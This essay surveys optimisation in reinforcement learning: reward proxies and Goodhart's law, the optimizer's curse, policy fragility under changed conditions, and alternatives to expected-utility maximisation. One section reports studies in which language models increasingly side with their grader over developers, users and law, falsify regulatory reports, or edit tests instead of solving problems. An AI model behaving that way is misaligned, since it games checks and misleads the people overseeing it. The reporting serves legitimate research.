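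This can happen when the estimate of $\alpha$ has the wrong sign. If the policy is $u = K_1x_1 + K_2x_2$, the system can be stable only if $K_2$ has the same sign as $\alpha$. Suppose noisy data give an estimate of $\alpha = -0.1$ when the true value is 0.02. A system with $\alpha = -0.1$ is much easier to control, and its optimal cost is below 2, compared with about 40 for the real system. But the controller designed for it has a negative $K_2$, so the real system is unstable and its cost is infinite.

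Some fitted models made the system look harder to control than it is, and their controllers also did worse than the optimum in practice. But a designer who ranks controllers by predicted cost will pass over these and choose from those whose predicted costs are too low. More data narrowed the spread, though the predicted costs took more data to settle than the controllers' real performance did. Less data was needed when the system's structure was already known and only $\alpha$ had to be estimated. The example is deliberately simple and the worst results came from its nearly uncontrollable setting, so it can't show how often the problem occurs in real projects.

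Bernat and colleagues also tried a model-free method, which adjusts the gains directly from the costs of simulated runs without estimating the matrices. Starting from a stable controller, it came close to the optimum in all three settings. But a designer who gets a cost of 40 doesn't know whether the algorithm is poor or the machine is nearly impossible to control. A fitted model gives some evidence about this, since the designer can use it to calculate how well the actuator can steer each combination of the variables. A designer using the model-free method lacks this evidence and might keep tuning the algorithm when the machine needs a second actuator.

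### When the reward is only a proxy

More data would eventually correct the scores in these examples, but it doesn't help when the reward measures something other than what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how this happens in a Markov decision process.

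A policy's occupancy measure $\eta$ records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. The expected return is the dot product $\eta \cdot R$, so each reward $R$ corresponds to a direction in that space. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Training moves the policy's point through this solid to increase the expected return.

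Let $R_1$ be the proxy reward used in training, $R_0$ the true reward, and $\theta$ the angle between them, with both taken as directions within the solid. From a starting point inside the solid, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move straight along $R_1$, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a face and slides along it. If the path then makes an angle $\psi$ with $R_1$, the proxy still rises at a rate of $\|R_1\|\cos\psi$ per unit of distance. But $R_0$ may lie on the far side of $R_1$, at an angle of $\psi + \theta$ to the path. In that case, the true reward falls if $\psi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\psi < \sin\theta$. As training continues, the path turns further away from $R_1$, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

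A designer who can put an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle can therefore stop training at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin\theta\,\|R_1\|$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved. For $\theta = 30°$, training stops once proxy return rises at less than half its maximum possible rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes, with random pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. The stopping rule always prevented this fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ would begin to fall, even if most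 of the others would keep rising.

The rule also depends on knowing $\theta$, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than assumed. In a comment on the researchers' blog post, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that a proxy that is approximately right everywhere isn't the real problem. If it is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises it is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best. In Wentworth's example, officials who wanted fewer snakes paid for dead ones, and people began to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure until the farms existed, and then it was useless. One of the researchers replied that their angle gives all states and actions equal weight, so two rewards can agree wherever present policies go and still be far apart by this measure. This answers the mathematical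 objection, but a designer who estimates $\theta$ from the behaviour of present policies may still set it far too low.

### Language models that side with the grader

A language model that follows the grader scores the same as one that follows its developers' intentions when the grader rewards what the developers want, and higher when the grader is wrong. Choosing the model with the best score therefore favours the one that follows the grader whenever their scores differ.

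Højmark and colleagues also looked for this tendency in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They again fine-tuned on invented documents, making 36 copies of each of four checkpoints from the o3 run. Each copy's documents gave opposite preferences to two of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of each of the other three. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

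The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and all of it comes from one training run. In a second honesty test, the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports. This test showed the same difference between early and late checkpoints as the promise test.

The researchers also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the retrained version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Training that rewards cheating can produce a broader tendency to please the grader, but the strength of that tendency varies a lot between models.

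### What better estimates can fix

Smith and Winkler's own remedy keeps the maximising and corrects the scores. Before choosing, the tester combines each score with a prior, a statement of how good such policies usually are. If the true returns of similar policies have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a score has noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with both distributions normal, the corrected estimate is

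$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\text{score} - m)$$

The noisier the score, the more the formula pulls it towards the mean. With $m = 10$ and $\tau = 2$, a thoroughly tested policy with a score of 12 and noise of 0.5 gets a corrected estimate of 11.9. A barely tested policy with a score of 14 and noise of 3 gets 11.2, so the tester should choose the thoroughly tested one. If all the scores are equally noisy and share the same prior, the correction lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change the choice.

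Adjusting the scores with the right prior removes the expected disappointment entirely, and the tester still picks the policy with the highest expected return. The optimizer's curse is therefore an argument against taking scores at face value, which a defender of optimality can fully accept. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. A team can estimate them if it has scored many similar policies, but it has little data to do so for a new kind of policy.

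Quadrupling the number of test runs halves the noise in the scores, which also halves the overestimate when the policies are equally good. A team can also retest the winner on fresh runs. Because the new score wasn't used to choose it, that score is unbiased for the conditions tested.

A policy's score can still be too high on fresh data if a fitted model produces the score. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no policy could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The standard method, which uses a fitted model to predict what would have happened under other assignments, estimated gains of around 60%. They prove that such false gains can occur even if the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data and a second model, fitted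 to separate data, is used to evaluate the policy. Two models fitted in the same way tend to have the same systematic errors. If a straight-line model underestimates fuel use at high speed, an optimiser will choose high speeds, and a second straight-line model will also underestimate the fuel used at those speeds.

Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in one leading journal, and all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. The reported gains could still be real. After the researchers shared their criticism, one of the teams working on real refugee matching established gains with a method that doesn't need a model of outcomes. It uses past cases in which a random assignment happened to match what the new policy would have chosen, and weights them by how likely that match was. The estimates are unbiased but can be very noisy when there are many possible actions.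 *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore builds the evaluation into the objective, optimising a trade-off between a policy's expected gain and how confidently a later test could confirm it.

The replies work best against random noise, because repeated runs reveal how large it is. Repeating a test doesn't reveal an error that the scorer makes every time, such as a bias in the fitted model or a reward that leaves out part of what the designer wants. A harder search can make such errors more harmful, because it reaches policies unlike any on which people have checked the scorer. A familiar example is a policy that depends on quirks of its simulator. This is the part of the case against optimality that the replies don't answer. A policy's score on the measure used to select it is weak evidence of how the policy will perform, although this doesn't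 show that maximising is wrong in principle. Better evidence has to come from a measure with different errors, ideally results in actual use. Where such evidence is scarce, some researchers would limit the search, by accepting any policy that is good enough (satisficing) or by choosing at random among the better ones (quantilizing).

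## How badly do learned policies do when conditions change?

Researchers have tested learned policies under deliberately changed conditions in simulated agents, a laboratory pendulum, robot arms and a Go program. The drop in performance ranges from none to nearly total, and a policy's score under its usual conditions is a poor guide to how large the drop will be.

### Five shifts in a gridworld

Wibowo and colleagues tried out their classification of shifts on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where an agent that sees only its surroundings has to reach a target without hitting any of ten obstacles. They used three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions using fresh runs. After 250 episodes they changed one thing and let the agents go on learning for another 150:

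- **Starting state.** The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- **Dynamics.** The obstacles began to move one cell per step.
- **Observation.** The agent's view slid by one cell along both axes.
- **Reward.** The prize for the target and the penalty for a collision shrank to a tenth, while each move cost a thousand times as much.
- **Implementation.** The software rounded the numbers from which the agent chose its actions.

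Before the shift, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. The table gives the average success rate afterwards, with the researchers' adaptation score in brackets.

| Shift | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 55% (0.45) | 72% (0.72) | 59% (0.57) |
| Dynamics | 80% (0.84) | 59% (0.45) | 46% (0.39) |
| Observation | 44% (0.53) | 56% (0.58) | 76% (0.73) |
| Reward | 75% (0.66) | 63% (0.61) | 68% (0.54) |
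| Implementation | 87% (0.76) | 82% (0.74) | 81% (0.78) |

The displaced view cut the success of DQN and A2C the most but did PPO little harm. Moving obstacles hurt PPO more than anything else, while DQN almost recovered from them. The adaptation score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{F \cdot E}}{1 + T\,(1-G)\,(1-E)}$$

$E$ is the success rate at the end, and $F$ is a weighted average of the mean success rates before and after the shift. $T$ is the share of the 150 episodes that passed before success returned to 90%, and $G$ is the rise in success rate from its lowest point to the end. An agent that succeeds throughout scores 1.

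Oddly, the score gives an agent credit for having been good before the shift, because of the adjustment in $F$. It also required PPO, which was at only 73% when the shift came, to do better than it ever had before to count as recovered. Many of the smaller differences in the table may be chance, because there were five runs per condition and they varied widely.

Wibowo and colleagues also collected results from two existing benchmarks for policies that had finished training and so couldn't recover by learning. A simulated running robot trained with PPO scored 5,751 in normal conditions and 901 with random noise in its sensor readings (standard deviation 0.1). The same amount of noise in its actions lowered its score by only 34%. In a driving simulator, policies trained on highways with a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training, 98 under mild changes of weather and light, 22 under severe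 ones, and 3 on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. The driving losses are approximate because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs.

### One pendulum, two models

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural networks to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. One learned on a detailed model of their laboratory rig, the other on a simplified linear model that leaves out friction. Going by the parameters they list, the simplified model lacks about 40% of the drag on the cart. Both networks received one point for every hundredth of a second in which the cart stayed within 20 centimetres of the centre and the pendulum within about 11 degrees of upright. Both learned to balance the pendulum in simulation. The second also balanced it in the detailed model, though the cart strayed slightly past its limit.

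On the real machine, the network from the simplified model failed in three of five runs, after roughly 4, 5 and 30 seconds. In the other two it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the motor jerked back and forth the whole time. The network from the detailed model balanced the pendulum without further tuning. It also recovered from taps that pushed the pendulum up to 14 degrees off balance, though more slowly in one direction than the other.

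Xu and Tran then simulated about 81,000 starting states on the detailed model. The better-trained network stabilised 57% of them and the other stabilised 20%. These figures are useful only for comparing the two networks, because the sampling centred on states from which a policy had already succeeded. Their analysis suggests that the missing cart friction was a main cause of the failures. That is plausible, but one of the motor's constants had even more influence in the same analysis. They also tested only one network of each kind, so luck in training may have played a part.

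### A shortcut that the usual return does not reveal

In these tests the physics or the sensors changed. But in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) changed only how often each of two familiar cases came up. The reward in a small gridworld is in one of two places, and the agent can take a detour to find out which. A probing policy takes the detour and then goes to the right place, while a shortcut policy always goes to the same place. When that place was correct 90% of the time, the shortcut policy earned a high return. Galozy then lowered this to 10% and ran both policies again without retraining. The shortcut policy's return fell sharply, while the probing policy's stayed about the same.

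A hypothetical example shows why the difference would have gone unnoticed before the reversal. Suppose the reward is 1 and taking the detour subtracts 0.1. The probing policy earns 0.9 whatever the odds. The shortcut policy also averages 0.9 at the usual odds, because it skips the detour and fails in only one run out of ten. After the reversal, it averages 0.1. If the detour subtracted slightly more, the shortcut policy would be optimal at the usual odds, and a tester who ranked the policies by return would choose it.

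Galozy's alternative test puts the policy in front of one fixed observation and varies what it has found out earlier. The measure $d$ adds up the differences between the resulting action probabilities. It is 0 for the shortcut policy and 2 for the probing policy. If the best possible return is $V_{\max}$ and a wrong choice costs at least $\Delta$, then under the least favourable odds a policy can earn at most

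$$V_{\max} - \frac{\Delta}{2}(1-d)$$

So a policy with $d = 0$ must lose at least half of $\Delta$ under some odds, however well it does under the usual ones.

Further training can also make a policy that handles both cases well worse at the rare one. In a second experiment, Galozy trained networks with memory on even odds until $d$ exceeded 1.9, then continued training on skewed odds. At 60:40, $d$ ended at 1.94. At 95:5 it ended at 1.74, and at 98:2 at 1.37, as performance on the rare case got worse while return on the common case stayed near its maximum. Networks with four times as many memory units did no better. Galozy also changed the size of the reward for the second stage, but $d$ stayed high at 60:40, which suggests that the skew caused the decline. These problems are deliberately tiny and were built to show that the effect exists, so they can't be used to estimate how common it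 is in large systems.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Many learn by imitating demonstrations. Their standard test, LIBERO, consists of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from differences in object positions too small to see.

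Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time. Here are success rates, in per cent, for five of the ten models they ran:

| Model | No change | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| The same, without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
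| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 76.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

All five look about equally good in the first column. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some, such as tilting the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. But they also moved the camera up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, and many people would expect those changes to cause trouble.

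The small losses from rewording instructions are misleading, because a policy can do well without using the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues found that policies also carried on with the original task when nonsense strings replaced the instruction. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for the spot where it usually stood. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 when the object was moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and for π0.5, a stronger model, at about 0.4.

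Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since then, but unevenly. In 2025 the best of the ten models averaged 69.6% across the finished benchmark. π0.5 reached 84.6% in the comparison in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. The *ΔWAM* model succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in an unusual pose, which had been the hardest change for several older models, but only 60.9% of the time with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The new model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* did well overall but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved.

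The newest test is harsher, partly because it includes faults such as delayed commands and missing joint readings. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that both scored 95% in normal conditions averaged 57% and 50% under disturbance. Under motion blur, one model kept about 68% of its normal success rate at every strength, while π0.5 kept 67% at the mildest setting and 0.5% at the strongest. All of these robot tests were run in simulation, so the losses on real arms could be larger or smaller.

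RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning and OpenVLA-OFT learned from demonstrations, yet their performance drops by almost the same amount when conditions change. The fragility therefore doesn't seem to come from maximising reward in particular, since imitation in a narrow set of scenes produces it too.

### KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. Its best-known method, the cyclic attack, is to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. The attack worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

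KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. At 65,536 positions per move, the attacker won 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary. The developers then added positions from the newer attacks as well, but another attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often than that against the undefended program, so the extra training made KataGo harder to beat.

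The researchers also tried two defences of their own. First, they alternated many rounds of attack and retraining. A new variant of the cyclic attack still won 81% of games against the retrained program, using 5% as much computing power as the defence had, though it did worse when the program searched more. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which all the vulnerable programs shared, with a vision transformer. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the new program was nearly superhuman and still lost to the original attack. These 2024 results seem to be the latest public tests, so it is unclear how well KataGo's newer networks would resist such attacks.

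An attacker looks for the positions where KataGo plays worst, so these figures don't measure how well KataGo does against ordinary opponents. They do show that a policy can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a human can exploit.

### Why training leaves such weaknesses in place

Training can correct only the errors that reduce reward during training. If the salad dressing is always in the same spot, a policy that reaches for that spot gets as much reward as one that looks for the bottle. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it would get little practice defending rings of stones if it never attacked them.

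A simulator adds errors of its own. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), a post about a lecture on simulators, Ben Recht warns that policies often fit quirks of the simulator that the real world doesn't share, and that this is a danger even in linear systems. Collecting more data from the robot may not fix the simulator, because an expensive robot always runs with its basic controllers on.

A system with one variable shows the difficulty. Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$ and the basic controller applies $u_t = -0.5x_t$. The recorded data then follow $x_{t+1} = 0.7x_t$. But the wrong model $x_{t+1} = 1.7x_t + 2u_t$ predicts the same data, since $1.7 - 2 \times 0.5$ is also 0.7. The two models' predictions differ only under a new policy. With $u_t = -1.5x_t$, the first gives $x_{t+1} = -0.3x_t$, which decays to zero, and the second gives $x_{t+1} = -1.3x_t$, which grows without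 limit. An engineer with only the recorded data couldn't tell which to expect.

A more detailed simulator doesn't always help, either. Recht mentions work on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion did just as well as a more accurate one. He writes, "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and those places are usually impossible to know in advance. *Discussion and Open Problems*, a web page on robotics research, concludes that narrowing the gap in performance matters more than narrowing the gap between the simulator and reality.

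### Domain randomisation and its limits

Muratore notes in *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* that every simulator is imperfect because it rests on a model. Domain randomisation, described earlier, allows for this by training a policy across varied models. Teams can vary mass and friction, as well as the look of a scene, such as the colour of its walls. A policy that depends on one exact value will do badly in most runs, so training penalises that dependence.

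There is good evidence that policies trained in simulation can transfer to real robots. One group trained policies on a carefully fitted simulator and used them, with no further training, to make three Phantom robots push an object to changing targets. The group also found that training on an ensemble of models made the policies more tolerant of modelling errors. Xu and Tran cite a successful transfer from a crude simulator, using a policy that had a memory and could work out from recent events how the machine was behaving.

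Varied training data had a similar effect on the robot models of Fei and colleagues, who trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with an unusual starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Randomising a simulator's parameters can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. Stanford's robot learning course, CS224R (2026), separates mismatches between simulation and reality in parameters, such as mass and friction, from mismatches in the form of the dynamics, such as complex aerodynamics or tyre behaviour. If a simulated drone flies only in still air, varying its mass won't expose the policy to gusts.

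Someone must also choose the distribution, and Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would even be. The usual method maximises average performance over that distribution, and Galozy's second experiment shows how this can affect a case that makes up 2% of the average.

Changes in conditions can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. A policy that keeps 80% of its success under one change and 50% under another would keep 40% under both if the effects were independent. When Fei and colleagues applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, it kept less of its success than independence would predict. Recht makes the same point about stability, noting that an engineer who varies each error separately can conclude that a system is stable when it is far from stable.

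Teams deploy the policy, see what goes wrong, add the missing effect to the simulator and train again. Recht, with some sarcasm, calls this the software way of thinking, in which people can always patch a mistake. It is a reasonable way to improve a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a box, but much less suitable where the first failure could injure someone.

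## Can reliability be written into the objective?

When a policy fails under changed conditions, defenders of optimality would question its objective rather than the idea of optimising. They argue that an optimal policy does what its objective rewards. If an operator can't tolerate a return of −50, the objective should penalise it heavily, and the policy that is optimal for the corrected objective will avoid it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the general form of this view: every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward.

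### The expected-utility argument

This defence rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. For a policy, an outcome is a complete run.

Policy A from the earlier example earns 10 normally and −50 after a shift, while policy B earns 9 and 8. If 1% of runs have shifted conditions, A has the higher average return, 9.40 against 8.99. An operator who especially wants to avoid the −50 can assign it a utility of −200 and keep the other utilities equal to the returns. A's expected utility is then 7.90, so B is optimal, and the operator is more cautious while still maximising an expectation.

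The argument depends on its axioms, one of which, completeness, requires the person to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that indifference is different from having no preference at all. A city might have no settled view on whether buses should brake more gently or arrive late less often. It still has to run some policy, but having to choose one doesn't give it a preference.

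Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, but a sensible-looking rule can produce them. Suppose an engineer picks the safer of two policies if their returns differ by less than 1, and otherwise picks the one with the higher return. Three policies earn 100, 99.4 and 98.8 and fail in 3%, 2% and 1% of runs, respectively. Under this rule, the engineer prefers the second policy to the first and the third to the second, but also the first to the third. The defender has the better case here, because the engineer would do well to change the rule.

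Independence is more contentious. It requires a person who prefers K to L to also prefer a coin flip between K and M to a coin flip between L and M. Limits on average failures break this axiom. Suppose a regulator allows at most 5% of runs to fail. K earns 8 and fails 4% of the time, while L earns 10 and fails 8% of the time, so the operator must choose K. Now suppose a coin flip before each run decides whether the operator uses the chosen policy or M, which earns 5 and never fails. K mixed with M earns 6.5 and fails 2% of the time, while L mixed with M earns 7.5 and fails 4% of the time. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the operator switches to L because its mixture earns more.

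Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such constraints don't always fit their formal notion of a goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves open whether objectives that break the axioms are unreasonable. The objective here has a flaw, since L is just as dangerous to the people near it no matter how many safe runs happen elsewhere. But a regulator who is responsible for a city's yearly accident total has a reason to care about the average.

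Continuity requires that if K is better than L and L is better than M, some lottery between K and M is as good as L, so no outcome can be infinitely bad. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the theorem for lexicographic preferences, which can rank safety strictly first and use return only to break ties. An agent that followed this ranking literally would give up any amount of return to cut the chance of an accident from two in a billion to one in a billion, and a delivery robot would never leave its depot. Most people who say "safety first" probably mean a very large penalty for accidents or a minimum standard of safety.

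### When nobody can supply the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices satisfy a longer list of axioms acts as if they had assigned their own probabilities to events. But acting as if a shift had a 1% chance is not evidence that it does. The choice between A and B depends on whether that chance is above or below 1/59, and an operator with a new machine may have no grounds for deciding which. Uncertainty that nobody can reasonably put a probability on is called Knightian.

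Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to make decisions without assigning a probability to every hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent based on it. An ordinary Bayesian agent weights its hypotheses by probability and maximises the average value. The infra-Bayesian agent can also hold hypotheses without weights. It scores each policy by its lowest expected value under any of these hypotheses and picks the policy with the highest score.

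Each hypothesis evaluates a return function $f$ as

$$a(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

where $\mu$ is an ordinary probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ a constant. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the value expected from them to $b$ instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start.

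The main test was a choice between two arms of a slot machine, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with an estimate of that probability.

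| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

With an accurate estimate, the Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky setting. The Bayesian agent that failed had an estimate that was off by a factor of 99, and a much smaller correction would have protected it. The regret figures imply that the trap went off in about 1% of pulls. At that rate, even a 10% chance of being in a risky world lowers the better arm's expected reward to −0.3, below the other arm's 0.3. In mostly safe worlds, caution lost more reward than catastrophes did. The infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 40 points in a typical run, while the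 Bayesian agent lost about 15 points per run to catastrophes on average.

In another test, the agent knew only that one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would stay with that arm even if the first kept giving more reward, which makes sense against an opponent trying to lure it into switching but is wasteful otherwise. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. So far, the infra-Bayesian agent handles only problems with few hypotheses and no changing states.

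The infra-Bayesian agent gives up expected utility but still optimises its score under the least favourable hypothesis. This scoring rule can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, because mixing in a third option may change which hypothesis is least favourable. A person can therefore reject the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still accept optimisation.

### The probability of success

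A driver has 36 minutes to reach an appointment. One route takes 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the other takes 33 minutes with a standard deviation of 2. If both times are normally distributed, the first route gets the driver there on time with probability 73% and the second with probability 93%. A driver who minimises expected time will therefore choose the less reliable route. The ranking depends on the deadline, though. If the driver has less than 33.75 minutes, the first route is also the more reliable one, and with 30 minutes the probabilities are 50% and 7%.

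The chance of success can depend on what has already happened, which complicates learning. Two drivers at the same junction with 5 and 15 minutes left may need different roads, but a policy that sees only the junction must treat them alike. Farhi therefore adds the remaining target $\rho$ to the state. The policy earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the target and 0 at every other step, so its expected return is its probability of success. If the original rewards can't be negative, the best achievable probability obeys a Bellman equation:

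$$q^\star(s,a,\rho) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} q^\star(s',a',\rho - r)$$

with $q^\star = 1$ once $\rho$ is zero or less. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise reliability.

Farhi tested this on grids of roads with random travel times. On a grid of 25 junctions, the learned policy went down from the central junction when it had less than about 17 units of time left and right when it had more. Farhi interprets the first choice as a shorter, riskier route and the second as a longer, safer one. In one example, extending the time budget from 80 to 90 raised the probability of arriving on time from 36% to 84%. A plot of that probability against the budget shows how much extra time raises it.

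The larger state lengthens training, which took 44 minutes on a grid of 10 by 10 junctions and 16.5 hours on one of 60 by 60. Farhi did not compare the results with existing routing methods, several of which compute the answer directly.

The equation above is exact only without discounting. With discounting, the remaining target has to become $(\rho - r)/\gamma$. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) updates its running total in the same way. Farhi's general equation leaves out this rescaling and also multiplies the probability by $\gamma$ at each step. The grid experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a route with eight links kept about 92% of its probability and one with ten links about 90%. This slightly favors routes with fewer links, regardless of their chance of arriving on time.

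A more basic weakness is that every failure counts the same, so arriving one minute late is as bad as arriving three hours late or not at all. Once a policy can no longer succeed safely, it will accept a 99% chance of a crash for a 1% chance of meeting the target.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Risk measures can take account of how bad the failures are. For a level $\alpha$ such as 5%, the value at risk (VaR) is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds in at least 95% of runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 5% of runs. For a random return $X$, Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, gives the definition as

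$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup_z \Big( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big] \Big)$$

The expectation measures how far the return falls short of a level $z$ on average. Here are policies A and B again, with shifted conditions in 4% of runs:

| | Mean return | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7.60 | 10 | −38 |
| Policy B | 8.96 | 9 | 8.2 |

A ranks higher under VaR because its disasters take up only 4% of runs, and VaR doesn't reflect how bad returns are below the 5% cutoff. A's VaR would still be 10 if the −50 were −5,000. CVaR averages the worst 5% of runs, which for A means four disasters for every normal run, giving −38. Petrik warns against a common shortcut that defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. For A that includes every run, so the shortcut gives 7.6 instead of −38.

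Neither measure fits Bellman's recursion, which works backwards from the end and assumes that the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the policy got there. Suppose a run starts with a reward of 0 or 5, with equal probability. The policy then chooses between a certain 4 and a coin flip for 0 or 10, and the designer wants to maximize CVaR at 50%, the average of the worst half of totals. A backward recursion evaluates this choice on its own. The worst half of the coin flip averages 0, so the recursion always picks the certain 4. The possible totals are then 4 and 9, and the CVaR is 4.

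A policy that flips the coin after a 0 and takes the certain 4 after a 5 does better. A quarter of its runs total 0, a quarter total 10 and half total 9, so the worst half averages 4.5. No policy that ignores the first reward can match this, even if it chooses at random. Most of the runs that start with 0 are already among the worst half, so raising their average helps, while a gamble after a 5 would create new bad runs.

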